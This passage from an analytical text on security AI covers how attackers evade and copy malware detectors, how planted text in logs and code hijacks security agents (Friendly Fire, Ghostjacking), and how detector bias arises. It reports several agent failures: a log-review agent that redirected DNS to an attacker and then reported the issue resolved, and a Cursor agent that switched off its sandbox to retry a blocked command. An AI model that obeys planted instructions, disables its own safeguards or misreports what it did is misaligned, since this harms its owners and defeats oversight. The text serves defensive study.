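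Attackers can query public scanners such as VirusTotal for free, but testing a disguise there may reveal it to the participating vendors.

If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, attackers cannot run it on their own machines. The vendor sees every query, can refuse some, and can change the model at any time without waiting for customers to update. Vendors whose products report back to them already have some of this advantage, which is how Sophos found the testing lab. But a cloud detector has to give its customers verdicts, and an attacker can become a customer by paying. Customers also need protection when a laptop is offline, so vendors usually keep some detection on the machine, where attackers can study it freely.

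### Whether a detector should depend on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers have since applied this principle to security systems in general, and by that standard a detector that fails once attackers understand it is weak. Tramèr and colleagues observe that spam and fraud detectors rely on keeping their models secret, because an adversary who learns the model can often evade it.

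A vendor can reply that the principle allows one secret, and that a detector's boundary is more like a key than a design. The vendor could publish how it builds and trains the detector, keep the learned weights private, and replace them if they leaked.

The boundary does play the role of a key, but it lacks the properties that make a key safe. Every verdict reveals something about the boundary, whereas people can use a good cipher millions of times without revealing anything useful about its key. A vendor's customers also typically share the same detector, while users of a cipher have different keys. A key can be replaced in moments, but when Yang and colleagues retested their copies of seven products after seven months of updates, the copies' average agreement with the products had fallen only from 97.5% to 95.9%.

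One of the 11 products, ClamAV, is open source and publishes the patterns it searches for. The attack, which used only verdicts, evaded ClamAV 75% of the time and the ten commercial products 75% to 92% of the time. Keeping their patterns secret gave the commercial products no visible advantage against this attack. Secrecy does delay attackers somewhat, because they must use queries to find patterns that they could simply look up for ClamAV.

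### Making extraction more expensive

A vendor loses little by hiding scores where nobody needs them. Rounding scores is less effective than hiding them. In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference, and an attack on scores with two or three decimals still did much better than one on labels alone. But the antivirus products in the later studies revealed only labels, and researchers copied them anyway. Analysts also use scores to rank alerts, and they want explanations, which can reveal even more about a model. A vendor can hide scores and explanations from people who send email to its customers, but an attacker who buys the product sees what any customer sees.

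Query limits work better against attackers who need millions of queries to copy a detector than against those who need a few dozen to map one file. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, 6.7 million would take 18 years and 4,000 would take four days, while the 67 needed for one file would fit into one day. Attackers can also divide the queries among accounts, and 100 accounts would cut the 18 years to 67 days. Ali and Eshete assume that attackers would spread queries over time or across internet addresses, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the use of many accounts as the modern form of the threat.

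A vendor could instead look for suspicious queries, such as long runs of nearly identical files, and answer them misleadingly, as Yang and colleagues suggest. However, a software company that scans every new build of its program also submits nearly identical files, so it would get wrong verdicts too.

Watermarking plants a recognisable pattern in a model's answers so the owner can later show that another model was trained on them. This could help a vendor sue a competitor, but it does nothing against a criminal who keeps the copy private. A detector that returns only labels has little room for a pattern, so the vendor may have to deliberately mislabel some unusual files. Attackers may also be able to remove the mark. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, tests whether rewriting the answers before training on them weakens the evidence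 of copying.

If each customer's detector differs, a copy of the attacker's own installation is a less reliable guide to the victim's. Proofpoint says its newer spam engine resists the Proof Pudding method because it updates in real time and scores mail differently for each recipient. Spam filtering suits this approach because people disagree about which messages they want, whereas ransomware is malicious on every computer. An antivirus vendor would have to create variation artificially, for example by choosing at random among several sets of patterns, and test every set for false positives. Faster updates would make an attacker's copy go out of date sooner, but each update could also introduce a false positive on every customer's machines at once.

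## Compromise: turning a security agent against its owner

Compromise means gaining control of what a security AI system does, which lets the attacker use its permissions. Planting text in a log is evasion if the text only makes a triage agent close an alert, but compromise if it makes the agent unlock an account or send out a list of passwords. The distinction is less clear when other software acts on the agent's verdicts automatically, for example by reconnecting an isolated laptop as soon as the agent marks its alert harmless. The owner of such a system has to protect the agent's verdicts as carefully as its actions.

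Compromise also differs from hacking the computer that the agent runs on. A hacker needs a software flaw or a stolen login to get in and use the agent's passwords, and the owner can patch the flaw or replace the login. An attacker can instead plant instructions in material that the agent inspects, without breaking into anything. The agent runs as designed, under its own account, so there may be no flaw to patch.

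### Through the surrounding software

A security tool is software that someone has to build, update and trust with passwords. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, checks programs for known flaws. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they build software, on machines that also hold the keys to their cloud accounts.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers took over Trivy's releases. In late February 2026 they exploited a mistake in the project's automation settings and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected dozens of existing version labels to malicious code, so organisations using those labels began to run it without changing anything themselves. Aqua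 contained the attack about three hours later, but the attackers got back in on 22 March.

The European Commission was among the victims. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Commission received the tampered scanner through normal updates and lost a cloud key to the attackers on 19 March. The Commission's own security centre got its first alerts five days later. A criminal group then published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The stolen key also gave management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used those rights.

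Trivy contains no language model, but an AI scanner would face the same risk. A compromised security tool can also keep giving correct results. In this case, the malicious code stole passwords and then let the real scan run, so users saw the output they expected.

Attackers can also hide instructions for AI tools in tampered software. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, two altered versions of Trivy's code editor extension, uploaded on 27 and 28 February, contained hidden prompts meant to make developers' AI coding tools collect data. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' machines. Binance did not describe the tool as a security product.

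### The confused deputy

Hidden instructions exploit a weakness much older than language models. In 1988 the engineer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing file. A user who had no access to that file asked the compiler to save output under the same name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own legitimate permission to act for a user who lacked that permission.

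The compiler's makers could have fixed this by checking the user's permissions before writing the file. This is harder to do with a language model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop it completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from a single sequence of text, whoever wrote each part. Training can make a model more likely to favour its operator's instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

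One recommended rule came out of an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger.

A security agent can become a confused deputy when it reads untrusted material, holds permissions an attacker would want, and acts without independent approval. Two demonstrations in the summer of 2026 met all three conditions.

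### Friendly Fire

In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack they called Friendly Fire. They tested it on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that read, write and run software. The researchers added hostile files to a copy of a public code library and asked each agent to test the library's security. Both agents ran the hostile program on the machine they were working on.

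Both ran in modes where an AI classifier judges each command and asks a person only about those it considers risky. The companies offer these modes as a safer choice than letting the agent run any command. But the classifier is also a model that an attacker can mislead, so its approval was not an independent check against this kind of attack.

The researchers developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Claude models detected that something about the added files did not fit, but ran the program anyway. AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully many times but gives no success rate, so the attack is possible but its reliability is unknown.

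The test was also limited in scope. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack works when the user has chosen a mode in which the agent approves its own commands. Milanov and Khlaaf stopped once their program ran, and did not try to break out of a sandbox or spread to other machines. In a cruder attempt, the maintainer of a real testing tool told AI agents to delete users' code. This failed against Claude Code, but other agents did not stop it.

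### Ghostjacking

A month later the Israeli startup Tenet presented an attack on agents that review security logs. When a firewall blocks a suspicious web request, it may record the request word for word. If an analyst then asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads whatever the attacker wrote. In Tenet's test, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent changed the company's DNS settings, which direct web visitors and email to the right servers, to point to the attacker. It then reported the problem as resolved. The firewall had worked correctly, and the agent's response caused all the damage.

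Tenet reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the model was Sonnet 4.6, which was not the newest Claude model at the time. The agent needed permission both to read the firewall's logs and to change the company's domain settings. With only the first permission, it could have misreported the blocked requests but not redirected the company's email.

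Estimates of how many organisations are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are vulnerable. That figure appears to be based on how many of them use the platforms involved. Of the 500, 42% use Cloudflare, whose firewall featured in the test, and 48% use the monitoring service Datadog. But companies that use these platforms have not necessarily connected an agent to them with the power to make changes. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500. The number of vulnerable Fortune 500 companies is probably higher than six, but no published evidence supports a figure of 250.

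Tenet sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it gains when companies fear them. It recommends blocking agents' outbound network access and having people approve commands. Any organisation can do both without buying Tenet's products, and Tenet has released a free tool for the purpose. It also claims that the real fix is to monitor agents and stop them as they act, which more closely matches what it sells.

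Tenet found some evidence outside the laboratory in an earlier test, when it sent fake error reports to organisations that use the monitoring platform Sentry. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that AI coding assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. The assistants were fixing bugs rather than doing security work, but they followed instructions in a log in much the same way.

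Planted text can also pass from one agent to another. In the Ghostjacking work, Sentry's AI read a fake report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then trusted that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. An owner who lets an agent read output only from trusted tools therefore still has to check where those tools got their text.

### Taking away one condition at a time

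Suppose an online shop has an agent that works overnight. It reads records of blocked web requests and suspicious emails, looks up related logins, and can change firewall rules, lock staff accounts and isolate machines. An attacker hides text in a request, and the agent responds by adding the attacker's address to the firewall's list of permitted visitors.

The shop could stop the agent from reading anything an outsider wrote. Conventional software would pass the agent only the time and source address of each blocked request, and the number of the firewall rule it broke. The agent could still block an address that had broken 400 rules in a minute. But it could no longer read a request to work out what the attacker wanted, or investigate a phishing email.

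Alternatively, the agent could read everything but change nothing, and write a report for the morning shift. An intruder who stole a password at 3 a.m. would then have until morning to use it, unless the shop paid someone to work overnight. Planted text could still distort the report. Even with read-only access, if the agent can search customer records and open web addresses, an attacker might get it to send the records out. Preventing this means removing one of the two abilities, and without web access the agent cannot look up an unfamiliar file on VirusTotal.

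The shop could also let the agent read and propose changes but require an analyst to approve them. If the agent proposes 200 changes a night and each takes three minutes to check, the analyst needs ten hours. With this rule, the agent can no longer respond in seconds or work unattended. The analyst also has to check the original evidence, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's account. Requiring approval only for the most dangerous changes saves time, but someone must decide in advance which those are.

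An owner can weaken all three conditions without fully removing any of them. One way is to apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For example, ordinary software outside the model could let the agent isolate up to five staff laptops an hour and refuse every request to touch servers, firewall lists or administrators' accounts. A hijacked agent could then cut off 40 laptops in an eight-hour night, which would disrupt 40 people's work but would not let an intruder in. However, if ransomware reached 50 laptops within an hour, the agent could isolate only five of them until a person raised the limit.

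Such limits have contained a real attack on Datadog. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), a summary of the company's own account, describes how an attacker got code to run in one of Datadog's automated build systems in February 2026. The attacker had full control of that process, but company-wide rules prevented the system from changing the main version of the software or approving its own changes. No passwords leaked.

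A sandbox applies the same idea to the agent's whole working environment. The agent reviews a stranger's code on an isolated machine instead of a developer's laptop. The machine holds no passwords, has no network connection and is deleted afterwards, so if the code is hostile, it has little to steal. But the agent cannot download missing components or test the code with the company's real database, so it may miss flaws that appear only there.

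### Damage without an attacker

Limits on permissions also protect against mistakes. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running Falcon, its endpoint protection product. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The file called for 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

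Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed at startup could not reliably download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Nobody had attacked CrowdStrike, and no AI agent was involved.

CrowdStrike ran its software in the kernel because software there can watch programs that would hide from ordinary software, and it sent out updates quickly to help catch new attacks. A bug in the company's checking tool let the faulty file through, and the company did not release this type of file to a small group of customers first, though it later began to do so. A gradual release would have delayed protection for most customers but crashed far fewer machines.

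An AI agent with similar reach could do comparable harm by misreading evidence. Defences against prompt injection would not help, because there would be no injection to detect. A cap on how many machines the agent can change per hour would help in both cases.

### Whether to use agents for defence

AI Now concludes that organisations should not use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. More precisely, it advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems or produce outputs that inform security-critical decisions. The last condition would rule out even an agent that only advises analysts, so removing an agent's permissions and having a person approve every action would not meet AI Now's objection.

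Companies that deploy agents point to the flaws the agents find. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, to look for flaws in software. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in the first month. Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, with a lower rate of false positives than human testers. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in Firefox. With Daybreak, OpenAI aims to build AI protection into software as it is written. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, OpenAI acknowledged that the same abilities can be misused and promised "proportional safeguards".

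Later counts make Glasswing look less impressive. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, of which its public register marked 217 (0.6%) as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck. The comparison is harsh, because most of the findings had not yet been made public and Anthropic had not checked many of them. Of the 5,276 findings that were listed in the register as unique and had not been withdrawn, 4% were marked as fixed. The register evidently leaves out some repairs, since Mozilla alone patched more than 217 flaws.

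Human review is the slow step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. At most 44% of the reports he examined were right, compared with the 94.2% that Anthropic claims overall. Flaws may be unusually hard to find in a well-tested program like curl, but Stenberg still had to read the false reports.

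AI Now objects that the agent may endanger the machine it works on, and even an undisputed count of flaws would not answer that objection. Mozilla's success is a poor test of it, because a company that scans its own code mostly gives the agent text written by people it knows, whereas Friendly Fire involved code from strangers.

AI Now's premise that models cannot reliably separate data from instructions is well supported. David C reaches the same view from the way the models work, and the attacks succeeded on models from two companies. Models can resist some attempts, as Claude Code did when it refused to delete users' code, but an attacker can usually try again. If an agent resisted 90% of attempts and each were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Tenet used one agent to attack another and found that each refusal helped the attacking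 agent choose its next wording.

Even on that premise, safeguards outside the model could still work. David C accepts the premise and recommends limiting what the system can do, while advising against language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI similarly accepts that a model update cannot fix the weakness, but blames the common practice of combining untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems in one process.

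AI Now replies that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two in Claude Code's. Tenet found a way to get data out of the sandbox in Anthropic's desktop app, which Anthropic then fixed. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that when a sandbox blocked a hostile command in tests of the coding tool Cursor, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again. These cases show that sandboxes can fail, and that an agent should never control its own. A sandbox can still add protection, because an attacker who needs both a hijacked agent and a flaw in the sandbox has a harder task than one who needs only the agent, though Friendly Fire did not test how much harder.

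AI Now also doubts the value of human approval, citing research that people tend to trust automated advice and pay less attention as requests pile up. Its own experiment did not involve human reviewers. The Cursor case supports the worry, since approving the hostile command took a single key press. But that evidence concerns developers who approve routine commands all day. An analyst who sees three requests a week to change the company's DNS settings would probably wonder why a log review required such a change.

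AI Now also argues that nobody has yet substantiated the claims about AI's offensive abilities, so the danger does not justify taking risks with defensive agents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face weakens this argument. OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion during testing, and Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected it with its own AI models. A model doing this kind of detection must read a lot of untrusted material, but it doesn't need the power to change anything. A defender can therefore get much of the benefit without meeting all three conditions, although AI Now's advice would still forbid using the results for important decisions.

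Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about Friendly Fire, while noting that the attack falls outside both companies' policies for reporting vulnerabilities. They do not mention a reply from either. Both companies have acted on comparable reports. After researchers presented flaws in coding agents at the Black Hat conference in August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Google changed how its agent decides what to trust when no person is present.

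Anthropic and Microsoft responded differently to the browser research that included the Cursor case. They declined the reports about their own products because users first see a prompt asking whether they trust the project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it. The prompt makes much less sense for a security review than for a developer opening a colleague's project, because the reviewer is asking the agent to find out whether the code deserves trust. AI Now says its attack did not require the user to accept such a prompt.

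## Bias: unequal protection and unequal suspicion

A security AI system can treat some machines or people worse than others even if no one has attacked it. Huang's entry on bias describes "unfair or discriminatory security practices, where certain systems are not adequately protected", which combines two problems. One is unequal protection, where a detector misses more attacks on some systems than on others, harming the owners of the less protected systems. The other is unequal suspicion, which harms innocent people by flagging some of them more often than others.

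Researchers also use "bias" to describe test data that differ from the data the detector will process in use. The resulting score can be misleading even if the detector treats everyone alike.

### How an average hides weak protection

Suppose a detector catches 99.5% of attacks on 95% of a company's machines and 70% of attacks on the rest, which run an unusual operating system. If attackers hit all machines equally often, the overall rate is

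0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 70% = 98.0%

Out of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses about 5 on the common machines and 15 on the unusual ones. The unusual machines are only one in twenty, but they account for three quarters of the missed attacks, and an attack on one of them is 60 times as likely to get through as an attack on a common machine.

A small test could easily fail to show this. With 200 attacks, only ten would be on the unusual machines, and the detector would catch at least nine of those about 15% of the time. Measuring the 70% detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 attacks on those machines. A vendor could collect them deliberately, but that much malware may not exist for a rare system.

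### Why some systems get worse protection

Detectors work best on the kind of software they trained on. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared Android apps from Google Play, which dominates in Western countries, with apps from other stores, which are more common in the East. The table shows the F1 scores of Drebin, a well-known research detector, after training on different mixtures of the two.

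| Training apps | Tested on Google Play | Tested on other stores |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play only | 0.776 | 0.265 |
| Other stores only | 0.415 | 0.658 |
| Mostly Google Play | 0.774 | 0.573 |
| Half and half | 0.740 | 0.659 |

Four other detectors also did much worse on stores they had not trained on. For Drebin, training on an even mixture of apps from different stores removed most of the gap and made detection only slightly worse for Google Play users. A vendor that collects apps in proportion to their numbers gets results closer to the third row, which favours the majority. The F1 scores do not show whether users of other stores would get more infections or lose more legitimate apps.

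The age of a detector has a similar effect. In McFadden and colleagues' three-year experiment, detectors that were never updated scored far worse than those updated monthly. Machines that are often offline, or whose owners delay updates, run older detectors than other machines.

Systems that read messages, such as scam filters, can be less accurate in some languages than in others. The best evidence comes from content moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested how well five open systems could separate harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than a native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew.

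One system missed the most harm and produced the most false positives in the same language, so unequal protection and unequal suspicion can affect the same people. Changing the threshold for that language would reduce one problem and worsen the other. Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if the test counts only false positives, because a filter that flags nothing has none. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company in this field, but they tested public systems on public data.

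### Tests that flatter detectors

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors have reached 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that two flaws commonly inflate such scores. Temporal bias arises when researchers ignore dates, so that a detector trains on malware from 2016, for example, and is tested on malware from 2014. Spatial bias arises when the test uses an unrealistic mix of apps, usually with too much malware. A detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.92 if half the apps are malicious, but 0.77 if a tenth are.

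Even with both flaws fixed, a detector's score can depend on which years happen to be chosen for training and testing. Chow and colleagues trained one detector on each of four years in turn and tested it on the following year. Its average score ranged from 0.42 to 0.83. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, adds that even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady.

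The choice of app stores can invalidate a test of a malware detector. When Chow and colleagues took harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other stores, the detector Drebin scored 0.899. When they swapped the sources in the test, it scored 0.082. Drebin had largely learned to recognise the store, so it would have passed malware on Google Play and blocked legitimate apps elsewhere. The flaw in the data inflated the test score and also produced unequal protection.

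Behavioural detectors face a similar problem because researchers usually train and test them in sandboxes. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined three methods that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, with 1% false positives. The methods caught about 17% on recordings from customers' Windows computers, and about 49% after being trained on such recordings.

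Part of the drop came from harder malware, since every malicious program in the customer data had already got past a vendor's other defences. Adjusting for this lowered the sandbox figure from 95% to about 60%. The rest of the drop came from differences between sandboxes and real computers. For example, some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox, so the detectors had learned to treat very short recordings as malicious. That does not work on customers' machines.

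These flaws are common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identified ten pitfalls that lead to over-optimistic results and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security venues. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 papers that used language models and found that their authors explicitly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the Android datasets they surveyed failed to follow at least three of the team's recommendations, though many of the datasets predate them.

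### Rite Aid's watchlist

The clearest case of unequal suspicion comes from shop security. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to compare shoppers with a watchlist of suspected wrongdoers. In a December 2023 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that employees had followed, searched or expelled shoppers because of them (FTC, 2023). A single photo caused over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores within five days.

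Some of the inequality came from where Rite Aid installed the cameras. About 80% of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. These figures imply that stores in the other areas were about six times as likely to have the system. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, shoppers in those areas would have faced more false accusations.

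The software's errors probably added to this. Alerts were more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the match was to a woman's name. Low-confidence alerts were more often wrong. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a photo that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees had not recorded an outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so nobody could calculate a reliable error rate for each group, and the FTC had to use confidence scores as indirect evidence.

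Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The company said it disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, and the case never went to trial.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam kept the kind of records that Rite Aid lacked. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists audited the model, with the city running tests for them on its private data. The model computed a risk score from 15 features, none of which was the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Investigators could demand bank statements from the people it flagged or visit their homes.

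The table shows the original model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. The city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of welfare recipients, so these percentages do not describe welfare applicants in general.

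The city chose to equalise the second measure so as to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which people with Western nationalities had warranted investigation and people with non-Western nationalities had not. This removed most of the gap between those groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and others. Before a live pilot in 2023, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

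The bias reversed in the pilot. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find anything, and the city shelved it. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. A model that passes a fairness test on one set of applicants can evidently fail on the next, so one test before launch is not enough.

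### Why the fairness measures conflict

The disagreement between the rows of the table was not peculiar to Amsterdam. Let p be the share of a group that has committed fraud, C the share of those people whom the detector catches, and R the share of its flags that are right. The right flags make up p × C of the group, and there are (1 − R)/R wrong flags for each right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the honest share of the group gives the false-positive rate:

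False-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − R) / R] × C

If two groups have the same C and R but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the detector never flags an honest person or never catches a fraudster.

A detector screens two groups of 1,000 people, with 200 fraudsters in the first and 100 in the second. In each group, it catches 80% of the fraudsters and 80% of its flags are right. It wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest people in the first group, or 5%, and 20 of the 900 in the second, or 2.2%. The owner could make these error rates equal by wrongly flagging 45 people in the second group, but then only 64% of the flags there would be right.

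Reducing one kind of bias can also reduce another, even when the groups' true rates differ. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one always increases another. If a software bug had caused 50 extra false flags in the first group, fixing it would have narrowed the gaps in both reliability and false-positive rates. The conflict only prevents a detector from being equal on every measure at once, so an owner should first look for errors that make several measures worse.

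The choice then depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a home visit or a frozen payment, the case for equal false-positive rates is strong, because honest people in every group then face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. If investigators have time for only a few cases, equally reliable flags mean that each case is equally likely to uncover wrongdoing, whatever the person's group. The owner can also make the choice matter less by reducing the harm of a wrong flag, for instance by asking for a missing document before ordering a home visit.

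### Verdicts that depend on who wrote the code

Language models can treat the same code with more or less suspicion depending on who is said to have written it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical pieces of code with different accompanying text. Half of the C and C++ samples contained a vulnerability. When the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer rather than a new junior developer, the five open-source models caught on average 18 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly the same number under both attributions, but some of the vulnerabilities it caught were different. It caught 12 only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the senior engineer.

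The task description had a more consistent effect. All eight models caught fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt stressed the benefits of avoiding false alarms than when it warned of a security breach, with differences of 14 to 36 points.

In each case, false alarms rose or fell almost exactly as much as correct detections. Only about half the models' flags were right in every context, which is little better than guessing when half the samples are vulnerable. The context therefore changed how often the models flagged code but did not help them tell safe code from unsafe code.

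*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. GPT-4o mini flagged 97.2% of vulnerable files under a neutral prompt and 3.6% when the prompt asserted that they had no such flaw. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two newest models in the study, fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. But under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o mini also flagged 97% of files in which developers had already fixed the vulnerability, and Opus flagged 88%. The high starting rates therefore exaggerate how much useful detection was lost under the reassuring prompt.

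It is hard to guess which group such a bias will favor. In one experiment in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), language-model reviewers approved code by women more often than code by men, although the two were comparably correct.

Alert triage also uses information about identity. The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives its model a person's role, team, usual working hours and on-call status. This is useful evidence, since emergency access at 3 a.m. is less suspicious from an on-call engineer than from a receptionist. Nobody appears to have measured whether a job title also affects verdicts when it is irrelevant to the alert. A system's owner could test this by replaying old alerts with only the job title changed.

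### Whether suspicion follows real risk

Defenders of these systems can argue that unequal suspicion may reflect real differences in risk. If fraud were more common in one group, a detector that flagged every group at the same rate would not reflect that difference.

This reply does not excuse Rite Aid's false matches. The system was meant to recognise particular people, so a group's rate of shoplifting cannot make a false match correct. Higher theft could in principle have justified putting cameras in certain stores, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid never considered whether its choice of stores would affect minorities more.

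The reply is stronger for Amsterdam, where flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often than flags on Dutch ones, as one would expect if the model had responded to a real difference. However, a flag counted as right when city staff agreed with it, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to see problems in applications from non-Dutch applicants, the training data would have contained the same prejudice. A fairer check would have experts judge a random sample of applications, including unflagged ones, without knowing the applicants' nationality.

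Shahriar and colleagues considered whether a code-review model might sensibly inspect a junior developer's code more closely. They argue that closer inspection would find more real flaws without raising more false alarms, but the models' detections and false alarms rose together. This argument is incomplete, because a reviewer who knew that juniors made more mistakes could reasonably flag doubtful code more often and accept extra false alarms. Two other results are harder to defend. The open-source models reacted even more strongly to an author's reputation for efficient code, which has little to do with security. In nine cases, a prestigious name led GPT-5.2 to flag vulnerable code it had otherwise passed, but it identified the actual flaw in only two of them.

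### When bias helps an attacker

Attackers can exploit a bias when they can put themselves on the side it favours. In the example of the unusual machines, attackers who discovered the gap and hit only those machines would reduce the detection rate from 98% to 70% without disguising anything. The Cylance bypass exploited a bias towards one video game, whose text anyone could copy into malware. Attackers can just as easily choose the author name and description of a code submission, and both code-review studies showed that they can use such details to get vulnerable code approved.

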